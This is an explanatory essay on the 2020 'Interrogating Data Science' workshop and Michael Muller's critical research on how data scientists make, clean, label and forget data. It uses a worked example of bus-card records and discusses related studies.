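# The "Interrogating Data Science" Workshops and Michael Muller's Critical Study of Data Science

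## What was the "Interrogating Data Science" workshop, and what led to it?

"Interrogating Data Science" was an online workshop held in October 2020 at CSCW, the annual conference on computer-supported cooperative work, the study of how people work together through computers. Data science uses statistics, programming and machine learning to draw findings or predictions from large collections of data. The workshop's eight organisers wanted to examine who decides what counts as data, and how those decisions, many of them unrecorded, shape the results.

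The workshop's organisers set out their plan in a seven-page proposal, *Interrogating Data Science* (Muller, Aragon and colleagues, 2020), and in a call for papers on the workshop's website. CSCW's organisers had moved the conference from Minneapolis to an online format because of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the University of Michigan School of Information (UMSI, 2020). The workshop's organisers planned a single four-hour session, short enough for people with families to look after and timed to suit applicants' time zones. CSCW's *workshops program* lists no date for the workshop, but the workshops with listed dates were on 17 and 18 October.

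Michael Muller is listed first on the proposal. He earned a doctorate in cognitive psychology in 1983 and worked at IBM Research from 1999 to 2025. By 2020 he was studying the working habits of "data science workers", a term he and his colleagues use for anyone who helps produce a data analysis or model, whatever their job title. Cecilia Aragon ran the Human-Centered Data Science Lab at the University of Washington and studied how people explore very large datasets. Her colleague Anissa Tanweer studied data science teams there and led a programme that applied data science to social causes. Shion Guha, at Marquette University, studied algorithms in child welfare and criminal justice, and Marina Kogan, at the University of Utah, studied social media in crises. Gina Neff, a sociologist at Oxford, was comparing what happens when different industries adopt AI. Cathrine Seidelin, in Copenhagen,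 explored data as a design material, and Katie Shilton, at the University of Maryland, led a project on the ethics of research with data.

### From records to a model

*How Do Data Science Workers Collaborate?* (Zhang, Muller and Wang, 2020) cites a scheme that divides a data science project into preparation, modelling and deployment, with ten smaller steps within them. The workshop focused mostly on preparation, or data work, which means defining, collecting, cleaning, selecting and labelling data before anyone builds a model. A model here is a rule computed from past cases and used to predict something about a new one.

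The way data is collected determines who appears in it. In *Critique and Contribute*, Neff, Tanweer and colleagues (2017) describe observing a team of academic researchers who used a transit agency's card data to study whether different communities got equal service. Passengers who paid cash were missing from that data. The team realised that poorer riders might be more likely to pay cash, and they had no way of knowing how closely the card users resembled the city's population. One of the researchers remarked that the system "was designed as a payment system, not a data system".

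The company's analyst then cleans the data by deleting any second tap on the same card within a minute, assuming it is a reader error. This cuts card 5 from twelve taps to six, because its owner always pays for a grandchild as well. Six cards are enough to illustrate the remaining steps.

| Card | Taps in March, after cleaning | Owner's age | Longest gap between taps, April to June |
|---|---|---|---|
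| 1 | 44 | 31 | 2 days |
| 2 | 40 | 35 | 3 days |
| 3 | 38 | 29 | 41 days |
| 4 | 12 | 68 | 9 days |
| 5 | 6 | missing | 75 days |
| 6 | 310 | 77 | 1 day |

One age is missing, and many modelling methods cannot handle a blank, so the analyst fills it with an estimate, a step known as imputation. The mean of the five known ages is 48 and the median is 35, both probably too low for a grandparent. Card 6 shows ten taps a day. It may be faulty, or a care home may share it among its residents, in which case deleting it as an outlier removes a dozen real passengers. Deleting it also lowers the average from 75 taps a month to 28. The order of the steps matters too. If the analyst deletes card 6 before filling in the missing age, the mean of the remaining known ages is about 41.

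Feature engineering means building new variables out of existing ones. The analyst creates a variable for commuters, defined as anyone with at least half of their taps in the weekday rush hours. This excludes a nurse who rides to a night shift five times a week. The last step is to label the passengers who stopped riding, so that the model can learn from them. Somebody must therefore define stopping. If it means thirty days without a tap, cards 3 and 5 have lapsed, but only card 5 has if it means sixty. Data science workers call such labels the ground truth, because they treat them as correct when training and testing the model. If a model is "90 per cent accurate", its predictions match labels based on the company's definition nine times in ten.

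Two careful, competent analysts could make these choices differently and hand over different datasets. Researchers in CSCW call this kind of work situated practice, meaning that people interpret the rules to fit a particular place, team and purpose. For example, an analyst told to "remove the outliers" needs to know about the care home to decide whether card 6 is one.

Critical data studies examines how people produce data and how data come to carry judgement and power. Neff and colleagues summarize its case in four critiques: data rest on interpretation, they lose their meaning outside their context, they reflect the social and technical arrangements that produced them, and people use them to negotiate and communicate values. Two members of the team had spent more than two years observing academic data science in the United States, and the other two had followed energy engineers on building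 projects. These observations made them doubt part of the critics' account, because the data scientists often knew that their data were partial and argued about it at work. The team argued that critics were usually targeting the boastful rhetoric around big data, and that it would be better to bring critics and practitioners into the same projects. Neff and Tanweer brought this position to the 2020 workshop.

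### The earlier workshops

The organisers placed themselves in human-centered data science, a field that joins computational analysis with qualitative study (interviews, observation, close reading) of the people who make data, use them or appear in them. Aragon, Neff and seven others brought the topic to CSCW on 28 February 2016, with a one-day workshop in San Francisco to draw up a research agenda. In their call for the workshop, *Developing a Research Agenda for Human-Centered Data Science*, Aragon, Hutto and colleagues started from the problem of how to use computation to study huge collections of data without losing the detail that an ethnographer gets from watching a few people closely.

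Most of the suggested topics followed from this, such as how to scale up qualitative analysis and how to connect one person's data with patterns across millions. The University of Oslo's *CSCW 2016* announcement describes a typical contribution, "Wide Field Ethnography", a cooperative way of analysing large ethnographic datasets both qualitatively and quantitatively. The topics also included ethics and privacy, chiefly in the use of online data. Aragon (2016) reported in *HDS Lab members organize and participate in Human-Centered Data Science Workshop* that more than 40 people from over 20 institutions attended. Muller was not among the organisers. CSCW's *Call for Participation in Workshops* lists him as a co-organiser of two other workshops at the conference, including one on crowdwork scheduled for the same day.

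Muller's own line of workshops began in Glasgow in May 2019 at CHI, the main annual conference on human-computer interaction. The 2016 organisers had asked how researchers should analyse data about people. In their call for the *1st CHI 2019 Workshop on Human-Centered Study of Data Science Work Practices*, Muller, John and colleagues (2019) instead asked how data science workers do their jobs. They hoped to develop a taxonomy of work practices and open issues. The organisers included interface designers from Bloomberg and from Project Jupyter, which makes software that many data scientists use. Much of the call concerns practical matters, such as better tools for cleaning data and debugging models, and ways to explain results to people who do not program. In a similarly practical position paper, *Data Science Work Practices from a Ubiquitous Analytics Perspective*, Knudsen and Carpendale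 argued that collaborative tools might lower the risk of analysts drawing false conclusions from datasets they had misunderstood.

Yet much of the later argument is already there. Muller, John and colleagues cited an estimate that handling data takes up 80 to 90 per cent of the effort in a typical project, which makes preparation hard to dismiss as a preliminary. They borrowed a contrast between data given by the world to a passive analyst and data captured by an active one. From Samir Passi and Steven Jackson, two of their co-organisers, they took the idea that students of data science can learn to treat rules as guidance and not as formal constraint, which amounts to situated practice. They also observed that people doing data science tend to skimp on documentation, apparently because stopping to explain gets in the way of exploring. The bus example has the same gap, since nobody writes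 down why card 6 was removed.

Aragon's and Muller's lines of research came together in January 2020, when the two organised a workshop with Kogan, Guha, Aaron Halfaker and Stuart Geiger at GROUP, a smaller conference on technology for group work, on Sanibel Island in Florida. *Mapping Out Human-Centered Data Science* (Kogan, Halfaker and colleagues, 2020) returned to the problem of 2016 and narrowed it to social media. People leave too many traces on these platforms to read without computation, but the traces record relationships and conversations, which are easy to misread without context. The organisers wanted to collect methods and pitfalls, and then move towards best practices, "or at least common" ones. The hedge suggests that the field was still unsettled four years after its first agenda.

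Of these three meetings, only the 2016 one took place at CSCW. The October workshop brought the subject back to CSCW, with four of the six GROUP organisers and Neff from the 2016 team.

### The call of October 2020

In *Configurations of Data Science Teams*, a later account of his research, Muller sorts the workshops he helped to run by purpose. Those of 2019 and January 2020 "explored" how people work with data, and the one in October 2020 "challenged" it. The calls do not divide so neatly, because the 2019 text already contained much of the challenge, but the tone did change. In their abstract in the CSCW (2020) companion proceedings, the organisers credited earlier researchers with insightful studies of "conventional work-practices" in data science, then proposed a "collective and critical look" at those practices and their "often invisible impacts" on the formal work, meaning the algorithms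 and statistics that usually get the attention.

The full call argues that people make the data in data science through individual and social decisions about what counts as data, how to define an outlier, or how to measure what they want to know. These decisions often go unrecorded, though several recent studies, some by the organisers, had documented them in real projects. The call concludes that straightforward accounts of data science as "objective" and "data driven" are wrong, and that algorithmic work depends on the judgement and aspirations of the people who do it.

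An analyst's decisions help shape the conclusion, though the term "data driven" suggests that the analyst merely reads it off the data. In the example of the six bus cards, a third of passengers have lapsed under the thirty-day definition and a sixth under the sixty-day definition. If the analyst has deleted card 6, the figures are 40 and 20 per cent. A manager who announces that the data show a third of passengers leaving is partly reporting the analyst's decisions to use the thirty-day definition and to keep card 6.

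How much this proves depends on what one means by objective. It is hard to dispute that every dataset reflects choices, and the data scientists whom Neff and colleagues observed did not dispute it. But the choices need not be arbitrary or the results unreliable, because an analyst can publish all four percentages and let readers see how far they differ. The call's remark about unrecorded decisions is therefore more important to the argument than its brevity suggests, since someone who sees only one figure cannot know that there were three others.

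The organisers wanted to go beyond criticism. They wrote that once researchers understood the human contribution, they could "constructively redesign both work and technologies". The call does not spell out what that would involve. For example, a team might agree that whoever deletes a record must give a reason that a colleague can check. Software might keep the deleted records and show each result with and without them. Neither change would do much alone, because people need both time to record their reasons and software that can store them.

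The call ends with eleven suggested topics. Some continue the 2019 programme, such as the human roles in data science and how people in different jobs see the same data differently. One of the more pointed topics, "Do data have politics?", echoes the title of a well-known 1980 essay in which the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that technical objects can have arrangements of power built into them. The question is a practical one for the transit cards, because an agency that plans its routes from card data will serve the neighbourhoods where people pay by card, whether or not anyone intended it. The team that Neff and colleagues followed feared that analyses of their data would amplify existing biases in this way.

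The organisers also asked whether there can be a "value sensitive data science". The phrase adapts value sensitive design, an approach in which designers work out whose values a technology affects and take account of them from the start. A bus company has some room to do this, for instance by asking the care home before deleting card 6. It has less room when the data were collected for another purpose, as the transit agency's were, because the most important decisions came before anyone thought of analysing the data.

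Another topic was explainable AI, the effort to give people understandable reasons for a model's output. The question was who speaks in the explanation and who reads it. The bus company's model might flag the owner of card 3 as likely to leave, with a long gap between taps given as the reason. An engineer will have chosen the form of that explanation, and a marketing manager will read it. The owner, who may have spent those 41 days at home with a broken leg, is the only person who could correct it but will probably never see it.

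## What is the evidence that people make the data they analyse?

The call of October 2020 made a weak claim, that analysts make choices as they work, such as whether to delete card 6 in the bus example. It also made a strong claim, that people decide what counts as data in the first place. Before the analyst opened the file, somebody at the bus company had decided to store every tap and to count each card as one passenger. Card 3 did go 41 days without a tap, so people did not invent the record. But those days became evidence of a "lapsed passenger" only because people had built a system that stores taps and had then defined lapsing.

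In *Configurations of Data Science Teams*, Muller restates the strong claim as a question: "how do data become 'data'?" He draws on Melanie Feinberg, a co-organiser of the 2019 workshop in Glasgow, who had argued in 2017 that people design data. Designers work towards a purpose and within constraints, and two designers can answer the same brief differently. On this view, someone designed the commuter variable in the bus example for a particular use, and it serves at least one person badly, the nurse on the night shift. The word "design" also does not imply cheating. Muller accepts that people make many alterations to data with good intent, though he adds that some people alter data deliberately for social or political ends.

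### Learning to apply the rules

For *Data Vision*, first presented at CSCW in 2017, Passi and Jackson (2020) studied people who were still learning to analyse data. They chose beginners because beginners stop and argue over decisions that experienced analysts make so smoothly that an observer can miss them. One of the researchers spent four months as a student in a graduate machine learning class of about 80 at a large university on the US East Coast. They also followed three two-hour workshops there, in which nine to thirteen students learned to analyse literary texts by computer.

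In the class, the instructor showed a picture of scattered dots and asked how many clusters the students saw. Most said three. He replied that he did not know, because he had not yet told them what makes two dots similar. They had assumed it was closeness on the page. He then showed several other ways to divide the same dots into two or three groups. Once he chose distance as the measure, the class could work through a clustering algorithm almost mechanically, merging the nearest dots and then the nearest groups until only one group remained.

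The students in the workshops needed a shared collection to practise on. They chose English Gothic novels because a complete set looked easy to obtain, although only one of them had a research interest in the genre. They then had to ask what makes a novel Gothic, which could be its title, the library's tag or the opinion of the literary community. They left the decision to a library curator, who supplied 131 novels.

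Next the students wrote a short program to extract everything the characters say, assuming that speech would appear in quotation marks. In the first novel they tried, the program found only one quotation mark, which turned out to be a scanning error. Some authors had marked speech with hyphens, others had used hyphens for unfinished sentences, and the scanning software had turned dashes into hyphens. The students decided to count only quotation marks, to keep things "relatively simple". The resulting dataset therefore leaves out any dialogue marked with hyphens.

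That outcome fits the strong claim well, but the same exercise shows a limit to it. The program split each novel at its quotation marks. Splitting a text at *n* marks gives *n* + 1 pieces, so a novel with an even number of marks should always give an odd number of pieces. Almost half the novels did, but the students thought this was an error because quotation marks come in pairs. The problem was actually in the other novels, which gave an even number of pieces. The students were free to let quotation marks stand for speech, but once they had, they could not choose how many pieces the program should return, and they could be wrong about it.

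Passi and Jackson call the skill the students were acquiring "data vision". It combines the ability to organise the world through data and algorithms with the judgement to know when and how to adapt an established method. They describe data analysis as "rule-based" but not "rule-bound", and compare it to chess, where the rules fix how a pawn may move but the player decides whether to move it. Their fieldwork is good evidence that the rules leave room for judgement, but weaker evidence of how professionals exercise it, because everyone they watched was a learner at one university. Inexperience probably caused some of the trouble with the novels. Passi and Jackson answer that learning to spot such mistakes is part of becoming an analyst.

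### What professionals report

For a 2019 study, Muller and his colleagues interviewed 21 data science professionals. They identified five approaches to data, ordered by how much the person intervenes. People may treat data as given, captured, curated, designed or created. The bus cards can illustrate all five. An analyst treats the taps as given when she accepts the company's file as it is. She captures data when she decides what else to collect, perhaps the drivers' counts of passengers. She curates data when she deletes double taps, and designs it when she builds the commuter variable. When she labels card 5 as lapsed, she creates data, because no such label existed before.

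*Configurations of Data Science Teams* reports that the interviews also raised the question of how people revise their collection methods during a project, and so change what counts as data in it. This question bears directly on the strong claim. However, interviews with 21 people about their own work can show that an approach exists, but not how common it is. The interviewees also could not know what they would have found if they had chosen differently.

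The strong claim has its best support in the making of labels. Much of the earlier research had looked at crowdworkers, who label records online, usually for small payments. Muller, Wolf and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels*, looked instead at teams that need domain experts, people with specialist knowledge of the subject, to do the labelling. They found three patterns:

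- **Principled design:** the team settles the labels before anyone applies them. The bus company would fix its thirty-day rule and keep to it.
- **Iterative design:** the team expects to revise its labels and plans for that. It might start with thirty days, come across card 3, and reconsider at the next scheduled review.
- **Improvisational design:** the labels, and even the way of applying them, change suddenly and without a plan. The marketing department might announce in July that anyone who has bought a bicycle does not count as lapsed.

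*Configurations of Data Science Teams* reports that clients sometimes imposed requirements after a team had finished labelling its data. A model that was 90 per cent accurate in June can then be less accurate in July, even though nobody has changed the model. However, these findings concern work that needs an expert. People probably have less to negotiate when the label records something anyone can check, such as whether a bus in a photograph is red.

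Zhang, Muller and Wang (2020) pointed out in *How do Data Science Workers Collaborate?* that interviews suit exploring a new subject but do not give a representative picture, so they ran a survey. Between January and April 2019 they posted requests on IBM's internal chat channels about data science, which they estimated had about 1,000 readers, and 183 people replied.

In each of five roles, between 87 and 99 per cent of people reported collaborating. Managers and "communicators", who pass results on to others, took part mainly in planning what to measure and later in evaluating and presenting the results. Engineers and analysts did most of the technical work in between, and domain experts were active at every stage. Managers and communicators also took little part in checking for bias, which the teams seemed to treat as a technical matter. A dataset may therefore have several makers, and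 the manager who chose what to measure may never see how an engineer turned it into a variable. This is especially likely because respondents reported little use of documents at that stage.

The survey's respondents were volunteers from one company, where most worked in small teams, and they could skip any question, which limits how far the findings apply. Their accounts also sometimes conflicted. Communicators reported working closely with managers, but managers reported less collaboration with communicators than with anyone else. Zhang and colleagues suggest that other people see communicators as passive because they mostly receive information. Whatever the reason, such reports should not be treated as measurements. The survey asked about tools, roles and habits, so it could not show whether another team's decisions would have led to a different result.

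### What observers saw

Observation can correct some of the weaknesses of self-reports, and Neff and colleagues did a lot of it. In academic data science, their team conducted 100 interviews and wrote roughly 2,450 pages of field notes and memos. In the building industry, they spent over 313 hours watching three energy modellers (engineers who predict how much energy a building will use) work on 18 projects. They paired each of the four critiques of data with a case from this fieldwork. The transit card data, which left out riders who paid cash, illustrated the critique that data rest on interpretation.

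To illustrate the critique that data lose their meaning outside their context, they described Rachel, an oceanographer working with measurements from dozens of expeditions. She traced a sudden jump in her results to a single cruise, but nothing in the dataset explained it. She found a researcher who had been on board, who told her that the instrument had been on a different sensitivity setting. Rachel could then correct the figures, and she later arranged for ships to record such changes automatically.

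The third case, the design of a hospital, illustrates how social and technical arrangements produce data. The owners had set what looked like an ambitious target for energy use but also seemed to want low construction costs. The design team of architects and engineers could not tell whether the owners understood their own target. The team searched for hints, argued about them, and turned its best guess into assumptions for the energy model. The model's predictions therefore depended partly on what the team believed about its client, even though the software was standard across the industry.

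In the last case, which concerned values, a team wanted to build a route planner for wheelchair users based on OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers make and edit. The map recorded pavements only as attributes of streets, so the software could not plan a route along them. The team set out to change this standard, and read hundreds of pages of old discussions to learn what the volunteers might object to. Some feared that separate pavements would complicate turn-by-turn directions. Wheelchair users disagreed about how much dropped kerbs mattered, and the team realised that it had overlooked people with impaired vision.

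The pavement story supports the strong claim more than Rachel's does. The pavements existed, and volunteers had recorded some of them, but in the data a pavement was not something a person could travel along until people agreed to make it so. Rachel's problem had a right answer, and once she knew the instrument's setting on that cruise, she could repair the measurements. People had made her data too, but she needed a missing fact that negotiation over values could not have supplied.

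Neff and colleagues found that data scientists often knew how partial their data were. This supports the 2020 workshop's claim that people make data, since the people doing the work said as much themselves. But it weakens any suggestion that data scientists need outsiders to tell them so.

The remaining criticism is of organisations. A researcher may know that cash riders are missing and still lack the time or authority to do anything about it. Neff and colleagues similarly warned that organisations may fail to make ethical decisions even when the people in them are ethical.

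The researchers were also careful not to overgeneralise their finding. The teams they studied had a lot of autonomy, and the academic projects were far from the profit motive that drives most commercial data science. The OpenStreetMap team may have been unusually conscientious. Two of the researchers worked for the data science initiative they were studying, and people may reflect more when an ethnographer is in the room. The fieldwork is enough to refute the generalisation that data scientists are naive about their data, but it is much weaker evidence about analysts at a bank or an advertising company.

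### How much do the choices change the answer?

All of this research shows that people make choices. Researchers can find out how much those choices matter by giving the same data to many analysts and comparing their answers. Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and their colleagues published the best-known project of this kind in 2018. In it, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against these players and nine did not. The teams' estimates of a dark-skinned player's odds of getting a red card ranged from slightly lower than a light-skinned player's to almost three times as high.

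The spread in the teams' answers is striking, but it mainly supports the weak claim. The organisers had already prepared the dataset, including ratings of each player's skin tone that two people had made from photographs, and the teams differed in how they analysed it. If each team had also collected its own records and rated the photographs itself, the answers might have varied more.

Testing the strong claim requires somebody to change the data. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, describe several cases where this happened. In one, researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it was right 74 per cent of the time. They then assigned the same pixels to five broader types and trained a new model, which was right 92 per cent of the time. Part of the gain comes from the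 merging itself, because confusing two merged types no longer counts as an error. Which set of labels is better depends on which kinds of terrain people need to tell apart when choosing a landing site.

In other cases, such choices caused problems for people who did not know about them. The creators of some public collections of MRI scans had processed the images in undocumented ways that made them easier to work with, and a model's performance fell by 47 per cent on newly collected scans. A much-used dataset on mushrooms has only two labels, edible and poisonous, because its compilers put every mushroom of "unknown edibility" among the poisonous ones. This is sensible for deciding what to eat, but researchers cannot tell from the dataset which mushrooms are known to be poisonous.

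Perhaps the cleanest comparison concerns ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to test image recognition. A 2019 study by Recht and others, which Högberg and colleagues cite, found that sampling the images differently could change the models' accuracy by a large amount, even when the source and the rest of the procedure stayed the same. Still, these cases were chosen to support a position, so they show that a decision about data can have a large effect, but not how often it does.

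Disagreement between labellers gives another way to estimate the effect. Several people usually label each record, and the majority decides the label. Suppose three out of five find a comment harmless and two find it abusive. The dataset will record it as harmless, with no sign that anybody objected. If the two belong to the group the comment is about, a different panel might well have reversed the label.

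Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on labelling from 2020 to 2025 and argue that this practice treats real differences of perspective as error. In one study they cite, changing the make-up of the "jury" of labellers altered 14 per cent of decisions about whether a comment was toxic. The proportion must depend heavily on the subject, since another study in the review found that disagreement over hate speech in conflict zones could reach 71 per cent.

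It also matters whether a label is meant to record a fact that doesn't depend on people's judgement. Radiologists disagree about scans, and the same radiologist may judge the same scan differently on another day, but they are trying to find out whether the tumour is malignant, which is true or false whatever they decide. It is much less clear that a comment can be toxic independently of how people take it. The strong claim therefore applies more fully to toxicity than to tumours, although people construct the labels in both cases. Högberg and colleagues argue that other choices would have produced a different ground truth, in reply to those who regard datasets as the best available record of natural facts. That is true, but some of the alternatives could be worse, and for tumours later evidence can show which ones are.

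Munir and colleagues also describe how, in many projects, a model now proposes a label and a person checks it. People are more likely to accept a plausible label than to do the work of disagreeing, so they still help to make the data, but often only by accepting what the model proposes. Muller's group at IBM had studied similar tools and stressed that people need to inspect and revise the algorithm's proposals.

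The review by Munir and colleagues is better evidence of what researchers have argued about labelling than of how most companies do it, and its 346 papers are not 346 separate confirmations. The team began with almost 31,000 papers and filtered them by keywords, which included "positionality" and "epistemic justice" as well as ordinary terms for labelling. Nearly three-quarters of the papers they kept came from CHI, CSCW and FAccT (a conference on fairness and accountability in computing), where criticism of this kind is common. They kept 18 of the more than 16,000 papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, partly because they applied a stricter filter there.

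The team also passed a paper at first screening when two of three reviewers agreed, and discussed disagreements until it reached consensus. A review needs a single list of papers, and people who build datasets face the same practical pressure to settle on one answer. Högberg and colleagues propose relieving that pressure by building more than one ground truth for the same problem and reporting how the model does on each. They acknowledge that the extra datasets and tests would cost more, but would weigh that against the consequences of trusting a model that works less well than its makers think.

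## Why does it matter if decisions about data are forgotten?

The October 2020 call mentioned only briefly that many decisions about data go unrecorded. Two years later, Muller and Strohmayer (2022) made this the centre of their argument in *Forgetting Practices in the Data Sciences*. Muller has since said that the paper drew on the workshops' results. Angelika Strohmayer had studied how sex workers warn one another about dangerous clients without alerting the authorities, which may explain why the paper treats some forgetting as protection.

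Muller and Strohmayer distinguish extrinsic bias from intrinsic bias. Extrinsic bias is already in a dataset when the analyst receives it, as in the transit card data that left out people who paid cash. Intrinsic bias enters while people prepare the data, for instance when an analyst deletes card 6 and so removes a dozen care home residents from the data. Muller and Strohmayer argue that researchers had studied extrinsic bias closely and built tools to detect it, but had paid less attention to well-meant changes to individual records. The boundary between the two depends partly on a person's role. Someone at the transit agency decided what its card readers would store, and only the people who received the data later would see that decision as a property of the data.

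Muller and Strohmayer do not think all forgetting is bad. Nobody could build a model while keeping every doubt about every record in mind. Programmers also simplify when they put a complicated calculation, such as a fare, inside a function that colleagues can use without knowing how it works. But if the fare comes out wrong, a programmer can usually open the function and read the code. Muller and Strohmayer argue that people who work with data often have no similar way to recover forgotten decisions.

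Suppose the analyst in the bus example fills in the missing age with the mean, 48. The colleague who receives the file next sees six ages and has no reason to trust one less than another. If she sorts passengers into under-40s and over-40s, card 5 joins the older group, and the model trains on a record of a 48-year-old who stopped riding. If the analyst had used the median, 35, the same passenger would have joined the younger group. In a file of a million cards, the colleague might notice a suspicious number of 48-year-olds, but she could not tell which of them really were 48.

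She could undo the step if the company had kept the original file and the exact code, so Muller and Strohmayer call this forgetting non-reversible only "in practical terms". But analysts often try several contradictory treatments and leave them all in the code, so a reader may not know which one produced the final data. In 2018 Rule, Tabard and Hollan published a study of more than a million Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine code, its results and written notes. In 44 per cent of the notebooks that contained results, somebody had run the steps out of order. In the bus example, the order of the steps changed the estimate of the missing age.

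### The forgettance stack

Muller and Strohmayer describe data work as a "forgettance stack", in which each layer hides the decisions in the layers below. The bottom layer is the measurement plan, which sets out what a team will collect. Such plans tend to record conclusions without the reasons. If the bus company's plan counts each card as one passenger, a later analyst cannot tell whether anyone considered that people might share cards.

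The team then chooses its data, often replacing the source it wanted with a cheaper or more convenient one. For example, it might plan a survey but end up using mobile phone records. As people improvise, the plan matters less to them, and they rarely write down how they departed from it.

The next step is cleaning the data. Muller and Strohmayer cite a paper on improving this step, which recommends replacing an odd entry with "a reasonable value" without specifying who decides what is reasonable. The owner of card 5, who pays for a grandchild, would have disagreed with the bus analyst about second taps, but everyone further up the stack sees only an infrequent rider.

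During curation, someone chooses which records to keep, typically by removing outliers, and may not know which values a colleague has already altered. The consequences can be serious when each record represents a person or a family, because a filter on income or home ownership might remove most of the disabled people in a dataset. Afterwards, the dataset no longer contains those records, and usually nobody can find out why they were removed.

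In later steps, analysts build new variables from these values, and labellers add the ground truth. Any disagreement among the labellers usually disappears at this point, although a model could have used it. Finally, the team trains the model and packages it with all the earlier steps inside. Some companies keep these packages secret to protect their intellectual property, so outsiders can test only the results. Courts and banks use such systems.

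This argument draws on other researchers' studies, and Muller and Strohmayer acknowledge that real teams move back and forth between the steps. It also doesn't show that forgetting creates the bias. Deleting card 6 skews the results equally whether or not the analyst records the deletion. A record helps later, when somebody wonders why the data contain so few elderly passengers and wants to find and reverse the cause.

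### A percentage without its history

Muller and Strohmayer illustrate feature engineering with a variable for how steadily someone has worked, calculated as weeks worked divided by weeks lived. They give no figures, so those in the table below are invented. Both people in the table studied for 104 weeks after turning 18 and did no paid work during that time.

| Weeks that count as available for work | 25-year-old who worked 260 weeks | 60-year-old who worked 1,560 weeks |
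|---|---|---|
| All weeks lived | 260 of 1,300 = 20% | 1,560 of 3,120 = 50% |
| Weeks since turning 18 | 260 of 364 = 71% | 1,560 of 2,184 = 71% |
| Weeks since turning 18, without study | 260 of 260 = 100% | 1,560 of 2,080 = 75% |

Counting every week lived makes the older person look much steadier, mainly because childhood takes up so much of a 25-year-old's life. Starting the count at 18 makes them equal, and leaving out time spent studying puts the younger person ahead. Each rule is arithmetically correct, but a lender ranking applicants by the score would get a different order depending on the rule.

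Suppose the team keeps only the percentage and the person's age. A later user who finds a score of 20 per cent for a 25-year-old cannot tell whether it means 260 weeks of work (five years) over a lifetime or about 73 weeks (less than a year and a half) since the age of 18. If the team also kept the definition, she can work out the number of weeks under either of the first two rules. Under the third, she also needs to know how long the person studied, because a score of 100 per cent fits both someone who worked for seven years without a break and someone who studied for two years and worked for five. Under all three rules, she still cannot tell when the gaps occurred or what caused them.

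The third rule also assumes that students do not work, which Muller and Strohmayer call an upper-class assumption. A 25-year-old who had worked every week since turning 18, including 104 weeks of study, would score 364 weeks out of 260, or 140 per cent. A colleague who had never seen the formula would probably take this for an error and might delete the record, removing one of the hardest workers from the dataset.

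### Data silences

Muller and Strohmayer connect these losses to *The Library of Missing Datasets*, a mixed-media installation in which Onuoha (2016) drew attention to "blank spots that exist in spaces that are otherwise data-saturated". She called them "missing data sets" and noted that the word "missing" implies that something ought to be there. Muller and Strohmayer call such gaps data silences, and apply the idea to what people lose within a dataset as well as to datasets that nobody has made.

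Their version also includes gaps that perhaps should remain. A 2024 Data & Society essay on missing data similarly points out that marginalised groups may create gaps on purpose to keep information about their communities from institutions. An institution may regard this data as missing even if the people it is about do not.

In *Data Silences* (2024), Muller sorts the silences into four groups. Inadvertent silences have no particular motive, as when the bus company treats taps as journeys and so misses the grandchild. Silences of care protect people. Muller and Strohmayer had described an Afghan translator who burned the papers showing that he had worked for the United States. He needed them to apply for a visa, but the Taliban were looking for people like him.

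Repressive silences prevent people from describing themselves as they are, for instance when a database accepts only "male" or "female". Obliviating silences are denials that data, and sometimes people, exist. Muller's example is the residential schools in former British colonies, where the authorities sent Indigenous children after taking them from their parents. People who wanted to hide the harm later suppressed the evidence.

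A table in the 2022 paper sorted fourteen entries into three groups: modest silences, silence as force, and ambivalent silences. Muller's 2024 revision moves most of the ambivalent silences into care and divides the forceful ones between repression and obliviation. The new scheme is clearer about motive but somewhat less cautious. For example, it lists "structural amnesia", an attempt to control how one is remembered, only as care, whereas in 2022 the term could mean either a person leaving behind a former name after a gender transition or an institution distorting its own past.

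Muller also moved syntactic silences, which occur when information does not fit the expected format, from the modest group to the repressive one. The repressive label fits a form with only two genders, but it does not fit the case of the students of Gothic novels whom Passi and Jackson observed. Their program missed any dialogue marked with hyphens, although nobody was trying to suppress anything.

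Muller also suggests that the forgettance stack may be an unintended form of obliviation. This groups an analyst who forgot to mark an estimated age with officials who hid evidence of crimes against children. In either case, a later reader may be unable to learn the truth. But the motive affects the remedy, because better software could help the analyst, while an institution with something to hide would not use it.

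### What would a record have to do?

In 2024, Muller proposed adding features to the software that holds data. The software would keep earlier versions so that people could restore them, and let people note who changed what, when and why, and what they were still unsure about. They could also search these notes and pool what they know across the different steps. A colleague working on the bus data could then restore card 6 and read that the analyst had deleted it because ten taps a day looked like a fault.

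The 2022 paper had also proposed a running tally. An analyst would name attributes to watch, such as age or race, and the software would count whom she was excluding as she worked and warn her when she passed a limit she had set. For the bus company, this might reveal that elderly passengers were being dropped from the data before anyone had built a model. But the software could count only passengers whose age was on file, and it would entirely miss people who paid cash.

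The main practical obstacle is the effort of writing things down. Jupyter notebooks make it easy to put an explanation beside the code, but 28 per cent of the 1.23 million notebooks that Rule and colleagues collected from the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2017 contained no text. Half of those with text had no more than 218 words. In a closer study of over 200 academic notebooks, most described the methods but only a minority discussed the reasoning or the results.

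These figures need some care because many of the notebooks were coursework, and some without text may have been explained in code comments, which appeared in 62 per cent of the full collection. Still, Rule and colleagues give a reason to expect the problem to persist. Exploring data leads to many dead ends, and analysts see little point in annotating code they expect to throw away. Software can automatically record what changed and when, but someone has to stop work to write down why.

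Notes may also fail to reach the people who need them. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) warns that people copy and adapt datasets so freely that a correction to the original may never reach the versions derived from it. Readers who do have the notes must still act on them. *Right the docs* (2023), a study of voice dataset documentation, says that documentation helps people detect bias but is "not sufficient for tackling bias" by itself.

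Muller and Strohmayer's own examples raise a more serious objection. Software that can restore any earlier version can also restore what somebody removed for safety, such as the address of a woman who has left a violent partner. Their 2022 paper partly addresses this danger by calling for "transparency but not surveillance" and proposing to attach a worker's signature to a change only where that is safe. Managers would see that someone had altered the data but not who. The 2024 paper calls for a record of who performed each action and does not repeat these limits.

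In *Memory Undone*, a proposal for a talk on work in progress, Makovska, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) approach the problem through deletion. They use "forgetting" as the general term for erasure, which removes a record or access to it; unlearning, which tries to remove a record's influence on a trained model; and exclusion, the decision not to collect something. A company may erase a passenger's taps and still have a model trained on them.

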